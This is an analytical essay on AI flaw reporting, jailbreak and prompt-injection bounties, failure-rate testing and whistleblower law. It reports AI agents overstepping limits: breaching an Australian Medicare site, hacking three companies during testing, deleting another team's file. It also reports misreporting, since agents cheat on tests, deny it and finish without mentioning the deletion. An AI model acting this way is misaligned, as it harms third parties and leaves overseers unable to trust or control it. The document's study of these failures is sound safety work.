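In 2025, Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed a more coordinated way of disclosing AI flaws, with a standard report form, company programs that have a broad scope and a safe harbor, and a system for passing each report to everyone it affects. *FLARE-AI*, which Longpre and others published in 2026, describes a working version of the form and the distribution system.

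The researchers first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws or incidents, run by developers, security organizations and public databases. Only three let reporters remain anonymous. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. The researchers also consulted 49 people from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Most forms identified the AI system only by the model's name, although the same model may behave differently in an app, on a website or with extended reasoning switched on.

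The new form starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It directs anyone who answers yes to the last question to the proper authorities, to keep them from submitting illegal images. The other answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting an accident doesn't have to answer questions about attackers. Only six fields are required.

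A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on models from four developers may currently have to fill in four different forms. If she tells only one company, it has little reason to warn its competitors. With *FLARE-AI*, she writes one report, and the system suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should receive it. She can choose among them or download the report and send it herself. The system doesn't store reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves.

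Several organizations have agreed to receive reports this way. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, and the designers fixed the problems they pointed out. No one has yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. It doesn't pay reporters or require anyone to act on their reports.

It could also create much more triage work. If ten organizations each spend an hour on the same invented flaw, one bad report wastes ten hours of skilled work, and curl's maintainers have shown how quickly AI-written reports can pile up. The researchers acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system without proper access controls. A coordinator such as the CERT center at Carnegie Mellon University, which already handles software flaws that affect several companies, could try to reproduce each report before sending it to the others. That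 would delay urgent warnings a little, but the first check would be done once instead of ten times.

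## What AI companies paid for in 2025 and 2026

Most AI vendors whose bounty policies mentioned jailbreaks in 2025 refused to pay for them. Anthropic chose to pay for one kind, the universal jailbreak. It tried to avoid arguments over what counts as a flaw by setting a list of forbidden questions in advance. To win the full reward, a bounty hunter had to find a single method that made the model answer every question on the list in detail.

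### Anthropic's invited test

In August 2024 Anthropic invited experienced testers to attack a safety system it had not yet released. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* says the company offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The system used classifiers, separate AI models that check messages to and from a chatbot and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of permitted material, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden material, such as recipes for mustard gas.

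Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

This was good news, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical for customers. A filter that blocked every question would have passed the same test, so a company that reports the result of a jailbreak bounty should also report how often its system refuses harmless questions.

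Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a demonstration of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no money until February 5, when it promised $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

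The classifiers held for five days, but four participants got through all eight questions in the last two. Anthropic judged one method universal and another borderline. It paid the two promised prizes to separate winners and gave another $25,000 to the other two participants, who had qualified for neither. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts the recipients of the $55,000 total as four teams. All four succeeded after Anthropic had offered the prizes, but they had also had more time by then, so we can't tell how much the prizes helped.

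Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The number who passed the first question was also 339, so the participant count may leave out people who failed it.

The challenge proved that a universal jailbreak existed. It is a poor guide to how soon a criminal would have found one, because two features of the contest made the hunters' work easier:

- An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough. A criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out.
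- Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use it could investigate people who kept setting them off and repair weaknesses as they appeared.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to mark about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent of those for one question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26 percent of all submissions, and it regraded the work of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. Errors this rare have little effect on a company's measurement of its filters, but a single one can cost a hunter $20,000.

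The public result also suggests how much weight the invited test can bear. Suppose hunters find universal jailbreaks at random, at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance that 3,000 hours of searching turns up none is

e^(−3,000 / 3,700) ≈ 44%

The invited testers could easily have missed a weakness of that kind, so their 3,000 hours without a success are weaker evidence of security than they seem. However, the two systems were different, and a rate based on a single find is very uncertain.

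The challenge was cheap for Anthropic, which paid about $15 for each hour of testing. Most of the hunters earned nothing.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

In May 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 and asked invited testers to attack an updated, unreleased system (Anthropic, 2025). That program ended on May 18. Four days later the company moved its participants to a continuing program on its new model, Claude Opus 4.

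Anthropic also started accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on social media or other public sites. Attackers can copy a published jailbreak without any skill, so an early report is valuable even from someone who didn't discover the jailbreak.

By 2026 Anthropic had redesigned the classifiers to address weaknesses that testers exposed. The new classifiers evaluate a question and its answer together instead of separately, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers. A first check that takes little computing power screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that takes more. According to Anthropic, the finished system adds about 1 percent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests, 87 percent fewer than before.

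Testers then made 198,000 attempts on the new system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the old rate of discovery, testers would find no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours 63 percent of the time, so not finding one is weak evidence of progress. The drop in successful attacks is stronger evidence. Anthropic did not say which improvements came from bounty reports and which from its other testing, but paid hunters probably contributed.

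### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened a similar bounty on July 17, 2025. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited experienced researchers to find a universal jailbreak for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. The jailbreak had to work on ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

The next call, for GPT-5, took applications from August 25 to September 15. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten questions and $10,000 for the first team to clear them with several jailbreaks. In April 2026 the company again offered $25,000, for jailbreaking GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required answers to only five questions.

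Shortening the list of questions can make a prize much easier to win. A jailbreak with a 70 percent chance of getting an answer to each question, independently of the others, would succeed on all ten questions 3 percent of the time and on all five 17 percent of the time. The five questions may have been harder, so hunters could not tell from the number alone whether OpenAI had made the prize easier to win.

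On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 call into a continuing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. It added GPT-5.6 immediately and ended testing of GPT-5.5 on July 27. People can now apply at any time, but they must still sign a nondisclosure agreement.

A continuing bounty program is better than a series of calls with deadlines. Someone who finds a jailbreak the day after a call closes can't collect a reward and may hold it until the next call, which gives attackers more time to find it too. A continuing program also lets bounty hunters start testing a new model as soon as it comes into scope.

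The larger reward may still be too small to attract many professionals. If OpenAI's safeguards took 3,700 hours to defeat, as Anthropic's did, $50,000 would pay about $14 an hour. To match a wage of $50 an hour, the reward would have to be $185,000. Experts probably work faster than the average participant in a public contest, and some would take part for the experience or the reputation, though a nondisclosure agreement limits what they can say about the work.

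When OpenAI doubled the reward, it did not report whether anyone had won the original amount. People outside the program therefore can't tell whether hunters' success or failure led the company to try to attract more of them.

### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

OpenAI's first bounty, in April 2023, covered security flaws and left out problems with how its models behave. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company asked people to send those through a separate form. On March 25, 2026, it began paying for some of them. As OpenAI (2026) explained, its Safety Bug Bounty covers problems that create a real danger of abuse even if they are not security vulnerabilities. It pays for four main kinds:

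- Prompt injection hijacks someone else's agent and makes it, for example, forward the user's bank statements to a stranger.
- An agent does something else harmful, such as carrying out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale.
- A model reveals OpenAI's confidential information, including details of its hidden reasoning.
- A user gets around account controls, for example by evading a ban.

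OpenAI's program excludes jailbreaks, such as making a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI runs separate private bounties for more dangerous material, including biology.

A report must also describe a flaw that an attacker could use to cause material harm and that OpenAI could fix with a clear set of steps. OpenAI does not pay for "general product improvements," according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Hunters may use only their own test accounts as victims. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much, up to $7,500 for a severe problem that happens consistently, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

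These conditions suit hijacked agents much better than agents that misbehave on their own. If an agent deletes the wrong files without prompting, there is no attacker, and the only remedy may be to retrain the model. OpenAI does accept other harmful actions by agents when the harm is plausible and material, but a hunter's payment would depend on the reviewers reading the rules generously.

A hijack has to work at least 50 percent of the time, which makes reports easy to check. If a hijack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing it work at least once.

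### Why OpenAI had paid only six rewards

By June 2026 the new program had paid only six rewards, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post puts the average payment over the previous three months at $250, the program's minimum.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty began in March 2026 and paid six rewards in about three months, or two a month. The critic's post dated the start to July 2025, which would mean about one reward every two months. The critic may have confused the program with the first biology bounty, which was in July 2025. The actual rate was nearly four times what the post implies, though still poor.

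The first two rewards had probably dropped out of the three-month window used for the later average. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the program, showed two rewards averaging $500 a few days after the launch. If the later average had included all six rewards, the other four would have averaged $125, which is below the minimum. If it left out the first two, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 altogether.

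OpenAI's security bounty program rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or more than 11 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Hunters found 14 flaws within about a day of the program's launch, with an average payment of $1,287.50, Fortune (2023) reported. However, security hunters already had years of practice on similar software when the program opened.

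The critic thinks the most likely explanation for the small number of rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already robust. The critic also suggests that too few people may be looking, or that OpenAI may be rejecting valid reports to save money.

Saving money on rewards is the least plausible motive for OpenAI to reject reports. Six rewards at the maximum would have cost $45,000, a trivial sum for a company that offered up to $100,000 for a single security flaw. OpenAI might still reject reports to save its staff's time or to avoid admitting a problem.

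Ignorance of the program is also a weak explanation, because the security press covered the launch. Hunters may have preferred better-paid work. Someone who can break into software has little reason to spend weeks on a $7,500 target when the same company pays more than ten times as much for other flaws.

The shortage could be partly because systems are robust enough that few attacks work the required half of the time. But there is plenty of evidence of less regular failures. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, including destructive actions and unauthorized access. The reports are unverified and involve many companies' products. An AI classifier found no real damage in about 41 percent of them but rated 121 as severe. Few of the people who posted the reports could have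 met OpenAI's conditions.

The critic also leaves out that OpenAI may move reports between its two programs, so a hijack that exposes a user's data could earn a security reward and not be counted among the six. The narrow rules, low rewards and rerouting together seem a better explanation than robustness alone. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing how many reports it has received. Six rewards from ten reports would suggest that few people are looking, while six from a thousand would suggest strict judging or many junk reports like those that overwhelmed curl.

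### What the main programs pay now

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards but announced no increase in its safety rewards. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a main product, and up to $100,000 before bonuses for an exceptional one. It pays bonuses for clear reports and for continued work on the program. It also promised people it had rewarded in the previous 30 days the difference between the old and new rewards, which reduces the penalty for reporting a flaw promptly instead of waiting for a higher reward.

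The figures for Anthropic and Google in the table come from the June critique.

| Program | What it pays for | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Security flaws in its products | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic biology | New universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| Google AI | Harmful actions, data leaks and other abuse of its AI products | $20,000 |
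| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents and other abuse | $7,500 |

Google pays more for flaws in more important products, so a flaw in Search earns more than the same flaw in its research assistant NotebookLM. It pays the most for flaws that cause harmful actions or leaks of sensitive data. It doesn't pay for jailbreaks or invented facts.

Microsoft has widened its bounty to cover all its products, including those that had no bounty before, and code from other companies, according to ITPro. This helps with flaws that start in one company's component and harm another company's customers, because the researcher no longer has to work out which company is responsible before getting paid.

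The largest reward goes to flaws that could seriously damage the company itself. OpenAI will pay more than three times as much for an exceptional software flaw as for a way to extract dangerous biological knowledge from its models, although a biological attack could do far more harm. The gap exists partly because criminals and brokers also bid for software flaws, which engineers can usually repair. But outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a biological attack, so a company that bases rewards on the value of a report to its own business will offer too little for reports of biological risks.

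Google's success with higher top rewards for ordinary software flaws suggests that OpenAI should raise its top safety reward first.

### A failure in 0.8 percent of runs

Suppose an agent deletes files it should have kept in 0.8 percent of runs. It would fail a 50 percent rule by a wide margin. But if customers run the agent a million times, it will do this about 8,000 times:

0.008 × 1,000,000 = 8,000

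Suppose a second flaw works 60 percent of the time, but only with an unusual combination of settings that customers use 1,000 times, so it causes 600 failures. A 50 percent rule would reward the second flaw and reject the first, even though the first does 13 times as much damage if every failure is equally harmful.

OpenAI's 50 percent figure applies to hijacked agents and has a similar weakness. An attacker whose hijack works 0.8 percent of the time can send it to 100 people and have a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For other failures, OpenAI asks for consistent reproduction. The critic notes that the company will consider a less reliable exploit if the impact is high and the hunter can show that the result was not a fluke. A rare failure could therefore earn a bounty, but hunters can't know in advance how rare a failure can be and still qualify.

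The critic would lower the threshold sharply or even accept a single occurrence. That goes too far, because a single occurrence is easy to fake and hard to check. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a 0.8 percent failure, a reviewer needs 373 runs. No person should do that by hand, but a computer can. The hunter could supply a test that runs automatically, and the company could repeat it 1,000 times. If each run cost 50 cents, the check would cost $500, which is worth paying to find out whether an agent destroys customers' files, though not to find out whether it makes rude jokes. The reward could then depend on

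failure rate × number of exposed runs × harm per failure

Only the company knows how often customers use each feature, so it would have to publish at least a rough range for the hunter to estimate the reward.

### Tests that count failures

A bounty hunter stops after finding a failure and earns nothing for recording the runs where the model behaved well. To measure how often a failure occurs, evaluators have to choose the tasks beforehand and count every run.

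In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on hacking exercises. It counted anything that went beyond the task or broke the rules as cheating, such as attacking the wrong system. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent, according to the Chinese journalist 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 percent.

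With 475 runs, the margin of error is about three percentage points for GPT-5.4 and a little over two for Mythos, so the difference between them is probably real. A bounty could have shown that each model sometimes cheats, but not which one cheats more often. The denials also mean that a bounty hunter can't rely on an agent's own account as evidence of how it behaved.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 tests of this kind. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In that test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of 20 models, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team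 was using, then finished without reporting it.

Only two of the 20 models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in more than half of their runs. A 50 percent rule would have treated the other 18 as having nothing to report, although some cheated in more than 40 percent of runs.

Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario only five times, and the margins of error on these rates are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, so we can't assume that GPT-6.2 Astra would misbehave 8,000 times in a million ordinary tasks. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it some reason not to offend them.

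A fixed set of scenarios also misses any failure its designers did not think of. Hunters can find these failures, and Gray Swan runs prize contests to collect new attacks for its tests. It has paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. Because Gray Swan also counted failed attempts, it could compare the models' break rates, which ranged from 0.3 percent for the hardest model to 11.4 percent for the easiest.

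The 2.8 percent figure comes from people competing for prizes, many of whom probably repeated whatever had just worked, so it doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary user or a lone criminal would succeed. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model.

### Failures that hunters provoke

Like London's thief-takers, AI bounty hunters cause the events they are paid to report. This is usually legitimate for a jailbreak or a hijack. A flaw that appears only under attack is still real, because an attacker would provoke the model in the same way.

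A provoked failure is harder to interpret when the bounty is for an agent misbehaving by itself. A hunter might build a story in which an agent's only route to its goal is blackmail, then report that it chose blackmail. This proves that the agent is capable of blackmail, but it is weak evidence of what the agent will do in an office. The hunter also has a strong incentive to keep adjusting the story until the agent chooses blackmail, and no reason to report the versions in which it refused.

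Luck can also produce impressive reports. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 percent of runs whatever the setup, and a hunter tries 1,000 setups five times each. The agent will misbehave at least three times out of five in eight or nine of those setups, which appears to satisfy a 50 percent rule. The hunter can report them in good faith. If the company runs each one another 20 times, nearly all will fall well below half.

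A program should therefore count only the trials it runs after receiving a report. For unprompted misbehavior, it should ask for the complete setup, try a few plainer versions of the same task, and pay more if the failure still occurs in those. It should pay nothing for tests on real customers' systems, because a hunter could otherwise cause the damage the program exists to prevent.

### The company as judge and publisher

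Anthropic decided which jailbreaks counted as universal in its own contests, although it had a large stake in the outcome. Its safety policy allowed it to release more capable models only if it could reduce their risks to an acceptable level, and it hoped the classifiers would make that possible. A universal jailbreak could therefore delay a product worth far more than a $20,000 prize.

The company seems to have behaved well in the public challenge. It published its judging rules, announced that its system had failed, and paid two people it did not owe. But it also had to decide that one of the four methods was universal and another only borderline. A company that wanted better publicity could have called both borderline and announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

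The biology programs are much harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for GPT-5.5 covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Companies have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until they have fixed it, and perhaps for longer if it works on other companies' models. But attackers would learn very little from the numbers of participants, hours, reports and rewards, and customers and governments could use those figures to judge whether a lack of successful jailbreaks reflects strong safeguards or a lack of effort.

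The critic also wants companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons. For ordinary agent failures, these examples would save hunters a lot of wasted work. For biology, a small independent panel could review disputes in private, much as a panel did for the Allen Institute's language model in 2024. The panel would need the power to order payment, because advice the company can ignore would do little for a hunter who has already signed away the right to publish.

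Secrecy can't remove the risk that a bounty spreads dangerous knowledge. To win Anthropic's public challenge, a participant had to obtain detailed answers about chemical weapons. Nondisclosure agreements and background checks reduce the number of people who see such material, but someone who signs can still remember a method or sell it elsewhere. Background checks also turn away talented people without a track record. One critic suggests letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment with no sensitive material.

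Anthropic can adapt its classifiers to any subject, so it could fairly easily run an open test on a harmless one. It could train a version to block mustard recipes as strictly as instructions for chemical weapons, invite anyone to get past it, and give the weapons questions only to people who succeed. Participants should have to report successful methods privately, because those methods might also work against the real system, but the open test would not give them instructions for a weapon.

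## Rewards and protection for insiders who report AI companies

Bounty hunters can test only the AI systems that a company lets them use, but several of the most serious failures that became known in 2026 happened inside the companies, during training and testing.

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had been researching medical spending and had already tried and failed to get private data from another Australian health agency. It retrieved public and non-public data from the site, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

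OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of training and test runs. On September 10 it emailed a public inbox for security tips, where Australian officials first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. He called it "fundamentally unacceptable," according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026). OpenAI apologized for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

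The email came 83 days after the breach, and people at OpenAI had known about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days. A reward for insiders might have shortened that 29-day delay, but it could have done little about the first 54 days if nobody at the company had noticed the breach yet.

An outside hunter could have found the weakness in the Medicare website, but could not have known that OpenAI's agent had exploited it. Anthropic's incidents were just as hard to see from outside. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's models hacked into three other companies undetected earlier in 2026. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). If each break-in took place in a single run, an employee who read 1,000 runs at random would have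 had about a 2 percent chance of finding one.

Outsiders can find such behavior when they have access to the models. In August, two independent testing groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, reported more cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tried to break into other organizations' systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But these professional evaluators could report only what they saw in their own tests.

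### Whom the law protects

California and the European Union protect some insiders who report AI companies, and Congress is considering a federal law to do the same, but none of the three offers a reward.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees who handle the gravest safety risks, and any employee who reports a violation of law | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who work with the company |
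| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and violations of law | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses and serious dangers | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities or the company | Federal agencies, the US attorney general, Congress or the company | The company or public authorities, and in some cases the public |
| Reward | None | None | None |
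| Status | In force | Before Congress | In force |

SB 53 applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

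Under SB 53, only employees responsible for managing the risk of "critical safety incidents" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and it is unclear how many people that includes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, explains that any employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading safety statement or a failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

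An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had independent reasons, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. A judge can also stop the retaliation while the case continues. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too small to deter companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

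Earlier drafts of the bill also protected contractors and board members. Legislators narrowed it in September 2025, shortly before they passed it, San Francisco Public Press found. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies worried about their trade secrets, and that wider protection would lead more people to misuse it. These concerns are fair for public disclosures but a poor reason to exclude contractors who report privately to the attorney general, since companies often hire contractors to test whether a model is safe.

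Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to warn Australia in August. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report it. The engineer could have argued that an agent that would hack a health agency might later cause a catastrophe, but a court might have disagreed. SB 53 also doesn't list foreign governments among the authorities that may receive such a report.

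The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including whistleblowers' family members. LawAI notes that this would matter in the San Francisco area, where spouses often both work in AI. The directive lets people go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The report must concern a breach of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could often report a neglected danger as a violation. But the Act mainly regulates AI that companies supply to others in the EU, and it may not cover an agent that a developer uses only in its own tests.

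### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 deaths. A fired whistleblower could get the job back, double the lost pay, and compensation for other losses. Companies could not use an employment contract to take away these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration.

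In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls this the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had each approved a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On November 12 lawmakers were still fighting over an unrelated part of it (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). It is unclear whether the final bill will include the whistleblower amendment. A broader draft law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also has a section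 on whistleblowers.

The most detailed list of improvements comes from Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, who support the bill. Their main proposals are:

- Remove a condition that the company must have failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. A whistleblower would otherwise have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and the company could point to almost any response as a defense.
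- Protect outside evaluators who test a company's models under a written agreement.
- Cover violations of state AI laws, so that someone who reports a breach of SB 53 also has federal protection.
- State clearly that a whistleblower can recover lost company shares, and protect employees whose visas depend on their jobs.
- Presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the company proves otherwise.
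- Fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation.

The first change matters most for incidents like the Medicare breach. OpenAI was reviewing its records in August, and it could have called that review an appropriate response even though Australia still did not know about the breach. The 90-day presumption would help in disputes about motive. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that the firing had nothing to do with her objections. Under the presumption, OpenAI would have to prove its explanation.

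In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin also supports protecting employees who report that a company has broken its own safety rules. She gives the example of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024.

None of these amendments would pay whistleblowers a reward. Luskin explains that Congress typically offers rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. The reward is usually a share of a fine, so it requires a law that companies can be fined for breaking.

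### Suing over a false claim to a government customer

An AI insider's best existing route to a large reward is to sue under the False Claims Act. An employee could sue if the company lied about its product to get US government money and the lie mattered to the decision to pay. Kevin Berich's suit over MORSECORP's false cybersecurity score is a close precedent.

Suppose an AI company sells a federal agency a $10 million service and certifies that its AI agent never left its assigned network during tests, but company records show that the agent left it repeatedly. If a court finds that the agency would have paid nothing had it known, the damages are $10 million and the company owes three times that, or $30 million. The employee who sued would receive between $4.5 million and $9 million. A settlement would probably be smaller, and the damages would probably be lower if the service was still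 useful to the agency.

The same employee would earn nothing for reporting an equally dangerous agent that the company had described honestly or sold only to private customers. The Act would not have covered the Medicare breach either, because OpenAI was testing an internal agent, the victim was a foreign government, and nobody had made a false claim for US government money.

Two proposals could make such suits easier. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would direct the Pentagon to require new reports from large AI contractors. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House proposal for a Pentagon program to track AI incidents, with provisions for protected disclosures. An employee might have grounds to sue if a contractor concealed a known failure when filing a report required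 to keep its contract. The false report would still have to affect payment, and the government can ask a court to dismiss a suit over a product it wants, as it did in Brook Jackson's case.

Employees can also report violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance if a company misleads investors about what its AI can do. These rewards can also be large, but they depend on harm to investors, not on danger to the public.

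### What a share of a California fine would be worth

California could reward whistleblowers by giving them a share of the fines it collects under SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue to collect it, according to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. At the False Claims Act's usual rate of 15 to 30 percent, an insider would receive $150,000 to $300,000 from a maximum fine.

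That is a small sum compared with what a senior researcher can lose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares he had already earned when he refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Suppose an insider who is forced out would lose $2 million in shares and two years of a $300,000 salary, or $2.6 million in total. If there is a 10 percent chance of this happening, the expected loss is $260,000.

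The insider also can't be sure of a reward, because the attorney general has to take up the case and win it. Suppose the chance of payment is 20 percent. The table compares three possible fines.

| Maximum fine | Reward at 15 to 30 percent | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | $150,000 to $300,000 | $30,000 to $60,000 |
| $10 million (an earlier draft of SB 53) | $1.5 million to $3 million | $300,000 to $600,000 |
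| $50 million (1 percent of $5 billion in revenue) | $7.5 million to $15 million | $1.5 million to $3 million |

Only the last two exceed the expected loss of $260,000. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill records a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A share of the original maximum could have been worth the risk, but even an insider certain to receive 15 percent of the present maximum would expect to lose money.

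Better protection could achieve much of what larger rewards would. If the law fully protected the insider's shares, the possible loss would fall to $600,000 and the expected loss to $60,000, which matches the best expected reward under SB 53. If stronger rules against retaliation also cut the chance of losing the job to 2 percent, the expected loss would be $12,000. Legislators should therefore strengthen the protections first, since they also help people who don't care about the money.

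Insiders can lose money by reporting even when they are protected from retaliation. If an insider keeps all $2 million in shares but the disclosure lowers the company's value by 5 percent, the insider loses $100,000. Employees who own large stakes in their AI company therefore have a financial reason to stay quiet, even if the company treats whistleblowers well.

A more basic flaw in paying employees a share of the fine is that some reports produce no fine, because SB 53 also lets employees report catastrophic risks that break no law. An employee could receive up to $300,000 for reporting late paperwork but nothing for an early warning that might prevent a disaster. California could instead pay fixed awards from a fund, with the largest going to people whose warnings prove both accurate and serious.

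### The case for and against paying

The strongest reason to pay whistleblowers is that they often can't return to their old careers. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested a colleague's dismissal, feared she would never get another job in technology. Several people who exposed misconduct at Meta spent years unemployed, according to San Francisco Public Press. Back pay ends when a case does, but the industry's few leading employers can quietly refuse to hire someone for much longer. An award could compensate for that better than a lawsuit against one former employer usually can.

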